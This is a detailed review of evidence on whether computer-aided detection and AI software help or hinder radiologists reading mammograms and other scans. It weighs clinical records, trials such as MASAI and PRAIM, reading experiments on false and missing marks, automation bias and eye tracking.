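Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on about three-quarters of Medicare screening mammograms, and clinics were replacing film with digital images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers this period of more settled use. It compares 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 66 US facilities between 2003 and 2009.

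Radiologists were no more accurate with CAD than without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations in both groups. None of these differences was significant. Radiologists did find more DCIS with CAD, at 1.2 cases per 1,000 examinations compared with 0.9 without. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, which is further evidence against the idea that radiologists only needed practice with CAD.

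The most worrying result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD (83.3% versus 89.6%), while their specificity did not differ significantly (90.7% versus 89.6%). So with CAD they seem to have missed more cancers without recalling more healthy women, the reverse of the result in Fenton's first study. Their d' was about 2.3 with CAD and 2.5 without, a difference that a change of threshold alone would not produce.

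This is the closest the clinical records come to showing that CAD causes misses, but the evidence is limited. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in all the mammograms read without CAD, they included about 225 cancers, and the difference in sensitivity amounts to roughly 14 of them. Half of the radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their examinations, so many of them read few mammograms without it. Lehman and colleagues warned that this was a subgroup result and that clinics might have used CAD more often on difficult cases.

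Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, but not differences between the places where they worked. Some 73% of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had been screened about a year before, compared with 58% of those whose mammograms were read without it. Cancers that appear after only a year tend to be smaller and harder to see. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for time since the last screening, age and ethnicity. But they did not list the year of the examination among the adjustments in their comparison of the 107 radiologists, so changes in equipment or practice over time could account for part of the gap.

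Even if the loss was real, false marks may not have caused it. Lehman and colleagues instead cited evidence that radiologists miss a visible cancer more often when CAD fails to mark it. They also estimated that, even if CAD worked as well as its supporters hoped, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. Either problem could lower sensitivity, and their data cannot separate the two effects.

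### One reader with CAD or two without

In Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) tested whether CAD could replace one of them. They reported the randomised trial, CADET II, in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*. The trial assigned 31,057 women at three centres in England to double reading, to one reader with CAD, or to both methods, in the ratio 1:1:28. Because most of the mammograms were read both ways, differences between patients could not affect the comparison.

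Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. The single readers recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. The two methods may have found different cancers. Both must have found at least 170 of the same ones, but the two readers could have found up to 29 that the single reader missed, and the single reader up to 28 that they missed. The 227 appear to exclude cancers that neither method found, so the reported sensitivities of about 87% are probably too high.

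In CADET II, one reader using CAD matched two readers, which is encouraging for CAD because a reader badly distracted by false marks would have struggled to do that. But the trial had no group in which one person read alone without CAD, so it cannot show how much the marks helped or hurt a single reader. That reader could have found some cancers because of correct marks, missed others through distraction or misplaced reassurance, and still matched two readers.

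Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology, a large practice in North Carolina, came closer to that comparison in a review of 231,221 mammograms. According to Imaging Technology News, a single radiologist had used CAD on each of 118,808 mammograms, and a radiologist without CAD had done the first of two readings on each of the rest. CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls, and Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* presented this as a rebuttal to Fenton's first study. However, the radiologists without CAD knew that a colleague would check their work, which may have made them less thorough than someone reading alone.

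The table puts the main comparisons side by side. In each cell the figure without CAD comes first.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton's first study, seven facilities before and after CAD | 80.4% → 84.0% (not significant) | 90.2% → 87.2% |
| Fenton's second study, 25 facilities before and after CAD | No change | 91.9% → 91.4% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3% → 85.3% (not significant) | 91.4% → 91.6% (not significant) |
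| Lehman and colleagues, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 89.6% → 83.3% | 89.6% → 90.7% (not significant) |
| Gilbert and colleagues, two readers and then one reader with CAD | 87.7% → 87.2% (not significant) | 97.4% → 96.9% |

The evidence that CAD increased false recalls is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased missed cancers. Lehman and colleagues also cite a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, which found that CAD significantly increased recalls but not the number of cancers found.

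### Why the records cannot settle the cause

A screening record contains the radiologist's verdict and, eventually, whether the woman had cancer, but usually not the marks the CAD software made. If a radiologist using CAD misses a tumour, the record looks the same whether a false mark distracted them, the lack of a mark reassured them, or they dismissed a correct mark.

Knowing where the software placed its marks only partly reveals whether they influenced readers. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports on a British project in which readers used CAD to re-read old mammograms from 315 women with cancer and 861 without. Readers were more likely to recall a woman if CAD had marked her films, even when she was healthy, and among healthy women larger marks were associated with more recalls. False marks may have led readers to recall these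 women. But CAD and readers both tend to pick out tissue that looks odd, so readers might have recalled many of the same women without the marks.

Even sensitivity is difficult to measure in a clinic. Levman (2013), in a defence of CAD, argued that comparing a group read with CAD to one read without it can understate the benefit. One reason is that researchers only learn about a missed cancer if it is found during follow-up, which lasted a year at most in these American studies.

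Suppose 100 women have a cancer that is visible on their mammograms. Radiologists without CAD find 70, and 10 of the other 30 are diagnosed within a year. The records count only those 80 cancers, so recorded sensitivity is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. If CAD helps radiologists find eight of the 20 slower cancers, true sensitivity rises eight percentage points, from 70% to 78%, but recorded sensitivity rises only about one point, to 78 out of 88, or 88.6%.

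This is a fair criticism of the sensitivity figures, but it does not fully answer the case against CAD. In the example, radiologists still find eight more cancers with CAD, while Lehman and colleagues found no such increase. CAD's defenders could reply that finding cancers earlier leaves fewer to find the following year, so the detection rate may fall again. Longer follow-up and random assignment address much of this problem, and the newer AI trials have both.

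### AI in current screening programmes

Screening programmes now use AI for more than marking suspicious findings. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which decided whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

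In early results, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers without more false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Those results didn't show whether the programme was also missing cancers. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, are a better test because, although some were not visible at the screening, others were missed.

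*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports two years of follow-up on the women. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse, and it did, but it was too small to establish that AI reduced interval cancers, as Gommers and colleagues acknowledged in a statement quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

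MASAI is much stronger evidence than the old records, and it shows that a programme can give radiologists marks without missing more cancers overall. It does not show that the false marks were harmless, because AI also changed how many radiologists read the mammograms. The benefit of giving higher-risk mammograms more attention could outweigh some harm from distraction. To isolate the effect of the marks, a trial would need another group in which AI sorted the mammograms but marked nothing.

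Germany's PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered about 463,000 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, with no increase in recalls. The software labelled more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal and the software had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so differences between cases may explain some of the gain, although the researchers adjusted for them.

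The radiologist reaches a verdict before seeing the safety net's alert, as under CAD's original instructions, so the main danger is again a less careful first reading. The "normal" label carries a different risk, because radiologists may be more inclined to trust an explicit message that there is nothing to find than an absence of marks.

### How many false marks remain

The AI-based system that Mayo and colleagues tested made about a third as many false marks as older CAD, but still marked about half of the healthy women. The gap with older CAD can be wider for other systems and cut-offs. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, measured a specificity of about 91% for a newer system, but all 204 women in their study had breast cancer, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary screening.

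PRAIM's safety net interrupted radiologists far less often. It produced an alert in about 1.5% of the examinations read with AI, and these roughly 4,000 alerts led to about 200 cancer diagnoses. Around 19 in 20 alerts were still false alarms, or at least did not lead to a diagnosis. That is about 20 alerts for each cancer diagnosed, compared with thousands of marks for each extra cancer found in Plano. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because CAD also marked cancers that the radiologists had already found, while the safety net gave no alert when the radiologist was already suspicious.

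Fewer false marks should reduce distraction and needless recalls, but they may also make radiologists more inclined to trust the software when it marks nothing. The system that Park and colleagues tested detected 84.7% of cancers on the mammograms that led to a diagnosis, but 67.2% on earlier mammograms from the same women, where a radiologist would have needed the help most.

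## Reading experiments: how wrong marks changed radiologists' decisions

In a reading experiment, radiologists judge a fixed set of images, and the researchers already know each image's diagnosis and where the software placed every mark. If a radiologist misses a cancer, the researchers can check whether the software had marked it, something else or nothing. Clinical records usually lack this information.

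### Experiments that varied the number of false marks

In *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments*, Zheng and colleagues (2001) varied the number of false marks directly. Seven radiologists read 120 cases without CAD and with four versions of CAD output. The software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and placed an average of either 0.5 or 2.0 false marks per image. For comparison, Mayo and colleagues counted 0.92 per image for conventional CAD. The radiologists did better with the most accurate version than without CAD. Their performance dropped as the marking got worse, and they missed more abnormalities in areas without marks.

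With marking sensitivity held constant, increasing false marks from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered radiologists' overall performance, especially on masses. For calcifications, the loss of correct marks mattered more. Overall performance reflects both missed abnormalities and wrongly reported ones, so its decline doesn't by itself show that radiologists missed more. Zheng and colleagues did report more misses in unmarked areas, but the marking had both more false marks and fewer correct ones, which makes the rise harder to attribute. Some of those misses probably happened because the absence of a mark reassured radiologists.

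A British experiment on virtual colonoscopy, a CT scan of the bowel, found much less harm. Stuart Taylor of University College Hospital in London and colleagues gave five readers 50 scans, half of which showed polyps. According to AuntMinnie's *Readers undaunted by VC CAD false positives* (2009), the software marked every polyp at both of the settings they tested, but one setting produced an average of 15 false marks per scan and the other 42. With the marks from either setting, readers identified 87% of the patients with polyps, up from 82% without them, while specificity fell from 84% to 79%. The setting with more false marks added a median of 4.4 minutes to each reading, compared with 2.2 minutes for the other.

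The software marked every polyp, so readers could not have been misled by a missing mark. This makes the study an unusually good test of false marks, and nearly tripling their number did not seem to make readers dismiss more of the correct ones. However, the readers had already searched each scan unaided, so false marks could hardly make them miss a polyp they would have found alone. With five inexperienced readers and 35 polyps, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest harm. People may also be willing to check only so many marks properly. Once readers had spent about five extra minutes on a scan, more false marks did not increase the reading time, which suggested to the researchers that readers were unwilling to spend longer.

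### Cancers that the software failed to mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when CAD misses a cancer. They used 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. CAD had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11, and put no marks on nine. Twenty British readers judged the cases with CAD's marks. All had used the software in the British trial with 50 readers, in which it had missed only about 30% of the cancers.

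The readers caught 52% of the cancers, far fewer than the 76% that readers had caught with CAD in the trial. Either the software's failures had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out, Alberdi and colleagues recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD. These readers caught 68%, so both explanations seemed partly right.

Six experienced readers then looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. Based on their comments, Alberdi and colleagues decided that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. CAD had put no marks on four of these and had marked the wrong place in the other two. The table shows the share of cancers that readers recalled, with and without these six.

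| What CAD had done | With CAD, all 30 cancers | Without CAD, all 30 cancers | With CAD, six removed | Without CAD, six removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong place | 53% | 66% | 55% | 67% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% | 33% | 54% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% | 61% | 73% |

Removing the six cancers narrowed the overall gap from 16 percentage points to 12, but the gap remained statistically significant. The gaps for cancers with no marks and for those with marks only in the wrong place also remained significant. The gap for correctly marked cancers was not significant.

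Readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women (specificity was 90% with CAD and 86% without), though the difference could have been due to chance. These averages give a d' of about 1.3 with CAD and 1.5 without. If the readers without CAD had raised their threshold enough to recall only 10% of healthy women, they would have caught about 60% of the cancers. A higher threshold therefore accounts for about half of the original gap in cancers caught, and the rest comes from readers with CAD being worse at telling cancers from healthy cases.

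CAD may not have caused the higher threshold. Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The groups were similar in experience, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. Readers with CAD also did somewhat worse on cancers that CAD had correctly marked, which we would not expect if wrong marks were the whole problem. These readers may have been more reluctant to recall women regardless of CAD.

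The study also does not isolate the effect of false alarms. For cancers with no marks, the gap between the groups reflects the effect of the missing mark. For cancers with marks only in the wrong place, it reflects the combined effect of the missing mark and the false ones. If false marks had added a lot of distraction, the gap should have been larger for these cancers, but it was only about half as large. This is only weak evidence against distraction, because the two sets contained different cancers and readers without CAD found the wrongly marked ones easier.

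The scoring could also have hidden some of the distraction false marks caused readers. Alberdi and colleagues counted a recall as correct if the woman had cancer, even if the reader had recalled her because of a false mark on healthy tissue. They deliberately did not study false alarms, and they tried to keep the software's specificity similar to that in the earlier trial. A better test of distraction would show readers the same unmarked cancer with and without a false mark elsewhere on the image.

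Several other studies suggest that radiologists miss some cancers because detection software left them unmarked. In the Italian experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that screening had passed as normal, 31 of them from women who developed cancer within two years. The radiologists read the set without CAD and then, one or two weeks later, with it. Sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

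These results depend on a scoring rule under which CAD could only add recalls. If a radiologist recalled a woman in the first reading but not in the second, the researchers still counted her as recalled with CAD. They based this rule on CAD's instructions, under which radiologists should not drop a finding just because the software had not marked it. The radiologists' actual second readings were less encouraging, since they reported a suspicion on the cancers CAD had not marked in only 31 of 304 readings with CAD, compared with 77 without it.

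Counting those lost suspicions would remove most of the benefit. The 19 radiologists detected cancer in 190 of 589 readings without CAD and, under the rule, in 248 with it. Subtracting the 46 lost suspicions leaves 202, or about 34% of readings. This figure is rough, and the rule may also have exaggerated the rise in false recalls. The lack of a CAD mark on the cancer may not have caused all 46 losses, because CAD marks were so common in this set that many of the films with an unmarked cancer probably had false marks elsewhere.

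Stephen Taplin and colleagues found a similar pattern in an American set of 341 mammograms. When CAD did not mark a visible lesion, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without it, Patient Care Online reported. The problem persists with newer software. In an eye-tracking study covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning.

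The British trial was better controlled, because each of its 50 readers judged the same mammograms with and without CAD. On average, CAD had no significant effect on their sensitivity or specificity. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) later compared the diagrams on which readers had noted suspicious areas with the positions of the cancers and CAD's marks. For cancerous areas that CAD had marked, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to report something suspicious when they used CAD. For those it had not correctly marked, they were 3.7 points less likely to do so. These opposite effects roughly cancelled out in the trial's average.

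It is unclear whether false marks contributed to the 3.7-point loss, because Alberdi and colleagues did not compare unmarked cancers on films that had false marks elsewhere with those on films that had none. They found that about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer were for the wrong place. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without, so false marks did not increase the total.

### Correct marks that readers dismissed

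False alarms could also lead readers to dismiss correct marks, and readers do dismiss many of them. In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) found that radiologists ignored 71% of correct marks. An early report on this research, Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, describes eight radiologists who rated 300 cases, 66 with cancer, and then rated them again after seeing CAD's marks. The marks raised sensitivity from 58% to 64% and the number of healthy women recalled from 76 to 85 out of 234.

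The 71% presumably refers to marks on cancers that the radiologists had not already decided to recall. If accepting just under a third of those marks added six percentage points to sensitivity, accepting all of them would have added about 20. The marks therefore contained much useful information that the radiologists did not use.

It is less clear that false marks led radiologists to reject correct ones. The roughly 600 false marks far outnumbered the cancers, so a mark on a spot the radiologist had considered harmless was usually wrong. Dismissing most of these marks was reasonable, but the study did not test whether radiologists would have accepted more correct marks if there had been fewer false ones. The appearance of the cancers also mattered. Radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark if CAD had marked the cancer in only one of the two views in which it was visible,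 and these cancers were often very subtle.

Dismissing a correct mark is also different from missing a cancer because of CAD. The radiologists in this experiment had already overlooked the cancer when they saw the mark, so those who dismissed the mark lost a possible benefit but did no worse than they would have without CAD.

Readers of chest X-rays have dismissed correct marks at similar rates. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* cites an experiment in which readers rejected 46 of 59 correct marks on small lung tumours that they had missed. Readers accepted correct marks more often with newer software in *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*. They initially missed 117 abnormalities and accepted the software's correct detection of 78, including 74% of the distinct abnormalities but only 55% of the obscure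 ones. Fewer or more convincing false marks might explain the improvement, but the two experiments also used different images and readers.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) reports on a trial in which staff said they could quickly dismiss most of the AI's false findings. But staff also dismissed positive AI findings on the X-rays of some patients who were later diagnosed with cancer. The researchers knew of only a few cases in which the person reading the X-ray had definitely made an error.

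### Why CAD may hinder the best readers

The average effect of CAD could also conceal differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for these in the British trial. They scored each reader on their results without CAD:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues also rated the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who had missed it without CAD.

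CAD raised the 44 lower-scoring readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. The six highest-scoring readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points with CAD, from about 40% to 26%, which amounts to roughly 13 fewer correct decisions out of about 90. Both effects were statistically significant.

The loss among the best readers is uncertain for two reasons. Povyakalo and colleagues were exploring the data, and chose the cutoffs between groups of readers after seeing where CAD seemed to help or hurt. They also picked the six best readers using the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so some of those readers had probably been lucky and would have done worse the second time even without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this effect was unimportant because discriminating ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated across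 readers, but a p-value of 0.08 with only 50 readers is weak reassurance.

The 2008 reanalysis largely avoided this problem by scoring readers on their combined results from sessions with and without CAD. It also found that the best 10 to 20% of readers did worse with CAD, this time on moderately difficult cancers that the software had correctly marked, so missing marks cannot explain the loss. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that marks might mainly distract good readers, or that these readers might learn from many false marks to be less suspicious of a borderline spot when it is marked.

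If that suggestion is right, false alarms can make readers miss cancers that they would have caught without CAD. The result is consistent with the suggestion, but the experiment did not test it by changing the number of false marks. The later analysis gives it only limited support. CAD had correctly marked just four of the 15 harder cancers, so missing marks could account for much of the loss on them. When Povyakalo and colleagues analyzed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, they found no significant effect in either group.

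### False marks on healthy tissue

The evidence is clearer that false marks make readers see problems in healthy tissue. In the 2008 reanalysis, readers were 12.3 percentage points more likely to note a healthy area when they could see CAD's mark on it, and 4.9 points more likely to call it suspicious. Correct marks made readers only 2.8 points more likely to call a cancerous area suspicious. This effect may be smaller because readers had already noticed many of the cancers.

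These comparisons involve the same areas with and without a visible mark, so odd-looking tissue cannot explain the difference. The British study of old mammograms, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, does not rule this out. Its readers recalled 7% of the healthy women whose films had marks and 2% of those whose films had none. Large marks indicated greater suspicion. Readers recalled 10% of healthy women with a large mark for a mass and 5% of those with a small one. For calcifications, they recalled 45% of those with a large mark and 3% of those with a small one, but only 11 healthy women had a large calcification mark.

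More recent experiments outside breast imaging have tested false marks separately from missing ones. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. Ten had at least one false mark from commercial AI software. The radiologists examined every scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. When they used the AI, they looked at its marks before the original images.

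Without the AI, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 63.3% of their ratings of the places the AI had falsely marked. With the AI, that figure fell to 23.3%, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these findings instead of nine. For board-certified radiologists, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, which was not a significant change. For neuroradiology specialists, it was 63.3% with or without the AI.

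The AI was useful overall despite its false marks. Sensitivity across all nine radiologists rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. Almost all of the gain in sensitivity came from the least experienced readers, whose specificity also dropped from 81% to 66%, although that drop could have been due to chance. The study provides little evidence on whether false marks distract readers from real aneurysms. At least 10 of the 12 aneurysms were in scans where the AI made no errors, so a reader distracted by a false mark would rarely have had a real aneurysm to miss.

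In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of false positives and false negatives separately, using chest X-rays. They told radiologists that the study was testing real AI systems, but chose the results themselves. Of 90 X-rays, eight healthy ones received a false "abnormal" result and four with lung cancer received a false "normal" one. Five radiologists first read all the X-rays without AI, then read them three more times with the same AI results presented in different ways.

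On the eight healthy X-rays, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary CT scan 51.4% of the time without AI, and between 80.5% and 86.0% of the time after a false "abnormal" result. On the four with cancer, they failed to recommend a scan 2.7% of the time without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time after a false "normal" result. With so few X-rays, a different selection of cases could easily have changed these percentages. The 51.4% error rate also shows that the healthy X-rays were hard to judge even without AI.

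A false alarm about a healthy patient can cause an unnecessary test but not a missed cancer. To test whether false alarms make radiologists miss cancers, an experiment would need to put a false mark on an X-ray that also contained a real tumour. Bernstein and colleagues could not test this because they gave only one result for each X-ray as a whole.

Radiologists can also defer to a wrong overall assessment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, which grades how suspicious the mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category.

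| Radiologists' experience | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist received suggestions on every mammogram, so the study does not show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. Those 12 may have been harder than the other 28. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and had a high error rate.

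The low accuracy after wrong suggestions covers both suggested categories that were too high and ones that were too low. Dratsch and colleagues also measured the effect of the too-high suggestions separately, and it was more than three times as strong for inexperienced radiologists as for very experienced ones. This fits the aneurysm results, where false marks mostly swayed novices. CAD hindered the best readers in the British trial, but that finding is compatible with this one because those readers got worse at detecting difficult cancers, not at recognizing healthy tissue.

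*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study from October 2026, found the same weakness among trainees. Radiology residents chose the correct next step for a breast lesion 84.0% of the time when a language model's risk estimate was sound, and 67.3% of the time when the researchers had made it wrong. Some of the wrong estimates were false alarms that overstated the cancer risk of a benign lesion. Diagnostic accuracy fell among early-stage residents but stayed about the same among advanced ones. The overall result combines inflated estimates with falsely reassuring ones.

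Radiologists may be more willing to question an AI than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined cases in which a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct warnings. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%) than with a human first reader (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen cut-off and the second readers' greater scepticism did not fully make up for them.

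### Test sets with unusually many cancers

Fewer than 1% of cases in routine screening are cancers, so researchers usually add many more to a test set. Cancers made up about a quarter of the cases in the Italian experiment, a third in the British trial, and half in the 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues. Without the added cancers, an experiment would need tens of thousands of readings to measure sensitivity with any precision, but adding them may change how readers respond to marks.

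One reason is that a mark is far more likely to be right in an experiment than at work. Suppose CAD marks 82% of healthy cases, as it did in the Italian experiment, and 90% of cases with cancer. If half of the women have cancer, 52% of the marked cases are cancers. If five in every 1,000 have cancer, about one marked case in 180 is. Radiologists therefore have good reason to take marks more seriously in an experiment. Experiments might exaggerate how often false marks lead to needless recalls and underestimate how readily radiologists learn to dismiss marks in practice.

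For unmarked cases, the bias could go the other way. Readers who realise that an unmarked case in a test set may well contain a cancer have less reason to relax than radiologists in screening, where almost every unmarked case is healthy. However, the readers in the 2004 study did not know that CAD would overlook two-thirds of the cancers. Only ten of the twenty returned a questionnaire about the test, but five of those ten thought the marks had been more useful than in the earlier trial, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

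That study also included an unusual number of CAD failures, so its average loss is a poor guide to the loss in practice. For the 20 cancers that CAD had not correctly marked, sensitivity was about 18 percentage points lower among readers with CAD than among those without. If CAD fails on a quarter of cancers and has no effect on the others, overall sensitivity would fall by less than five points. If it fails on one in 10, the loss would be under two points, and correct marks could offset that by helping readers find a few more cancers.

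Radiologists also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The Italian researchers called this a "halo effect" and expected it to make radiologists more alert and more willing to recall women. The eight radiologists in Nishikawa's experiment wanted to recall 32% of the healthy women before they saw CAD's marks. In the US clinics that Lehman and colleagues studied, radiologists recalled about 9%. Alberdi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which radiologists' accuracy in a test was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic.

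As Alberdi and colleagues point out, an excess of cancers can't by itself explain a difference between readings with and without CAD if both used the same cases. It mainly makes the size of the effect uncertain. The study of mark sizes, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, came closer to screening conditions. Only about 3% of its roughly 10,000 cases were cancers, including some that women developed years later. Its readers also trained for two months, during which the share of cancers gradually fell from 25% to 5% to get them used to dismissing marks. They still recalled healthy women with marks more often than those without. However, unlike in real screening, their decisions had no consequences for the women.

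## Eye tracking and laboratory search: how wrong marks changed attention

A radiologist who fails to report a cancer may never have looked at it, or may have looked and decided that it was harmless. Experiments that record only the radiologist's decision cannot show which happened. Eye tracking can, at least roughly, so researchers can use it to check whether false marks draw attention away from real cancers.

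### What eye tracking measures

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a typical eye tracker. A small device in front of the screen shines infrared light on the radiologist's eyes, and a camera records the reflections. Software then calculates where on the screen the radiologist is looking.

Eyes move in jumps, and the pauses between jumps are called fixations. People see fine detail only near the point they are fixating. Researchers count the fixations, measure how long they last, and record how long the radiologist takes to first fixate on a cancer. To estimate how much of the breast the radiologist examined, they draw a circle around each fixation and add up the area inside the circles. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and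 Visual Search*, used a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle, which is about 2.6 cm on a screen 60 cm away.

Researchers can then sort missed cancers into three types. In a search error, the radiologist's gaze never reached the cancer. In a recognition error, the radiologist looked at the cancer too briefly to examine it. In a decision error, the radiologist looked for long enough but still didn't report it. Researchers draw the line between recognition and decision errors by convention, because the tracker records where the eyes point, not what the radiologist notices.

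The type of error does not reveal what caused it, because a distracting false mark and a reassuring lack of marks should both lead to search errors.

### Why people miss rare targets more often

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if the targets are no harder to see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for a tool in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

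*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reviews several explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People answer "absent" faster in these searches, so haste probably plays a part. But they still miss more targets when experimenters tell them to slow down or make them wait before answering. Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. Letting people correct their last answer reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

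More of the effect seems to come from people ending their search sooner and demanding more evidence. In an eye-tracking experiment by Rich and colleagues (2008), most misses of rare targets happened because people stopped searching before their eyes reached the target. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that when targets became rare, people could still distinguish them from non-targets equally well (d' stayed the same), but they needed more evidence to report one. Requiring more evidence makes sense when targets are rare, so it is a mistake only if people give too little weight to the harm of a miss.

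The evidence on professionals is mixed. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer into a screening service's normal work over six months, and readers missed more of them than when cancers were common. Gur and colleagues (2003) found that the base rate made little difference to how well readers detected abnormalities such as nodules and rib fractures. However, they measured performance across all thresholds, so they could have missed a change in the threshold readers used.

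Software can also change how common cancer is among the examinations a radiologist reads. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that if AI sorts examinations by risk, radiologists reading a list with more cancers may shift their threshold without realising it. A mark, or the lack of one, can have a similar effect on a single image.

### Laboratory searches with marks

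Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked people's eyes as they searched for a letter T among Ls, with software marking some of the letters. People who had the marks examined less of the display. Kunar and colleagues cite the experiment as showing, like their own, that people do worse on targets the software fails to mark than they would without the software. Examining less of the display would explain this. But the experiment doesn't show that false marks in particular are the cause, because correct marks can also teach people to look mainly at marked letters.

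Kunar and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of false marks. They pasted pictures of breast masses into normal mammograms and ran five experiments, each with 24 volunteers whose average age was in the low to mid twenties. In the first experiment, all the volunteers looked for the same cancer without software. They missed 0.7% of the cancers when half of the images contained one, and 10.2% when only 2% of the images did.

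The second experiment added a red box as the software's mark. Each volunteer saw 5,000 images, of which 100 (2%) contained the cancer. The box was around the cancer in 60 of these, somewhere else on the breast in 20, and absent in 20. It also appeared on 24% of the healthy images. Kunar and colleagues told the volunteers that the box would probably highlight the cancer if there was one, but that it could be wrong or missing.

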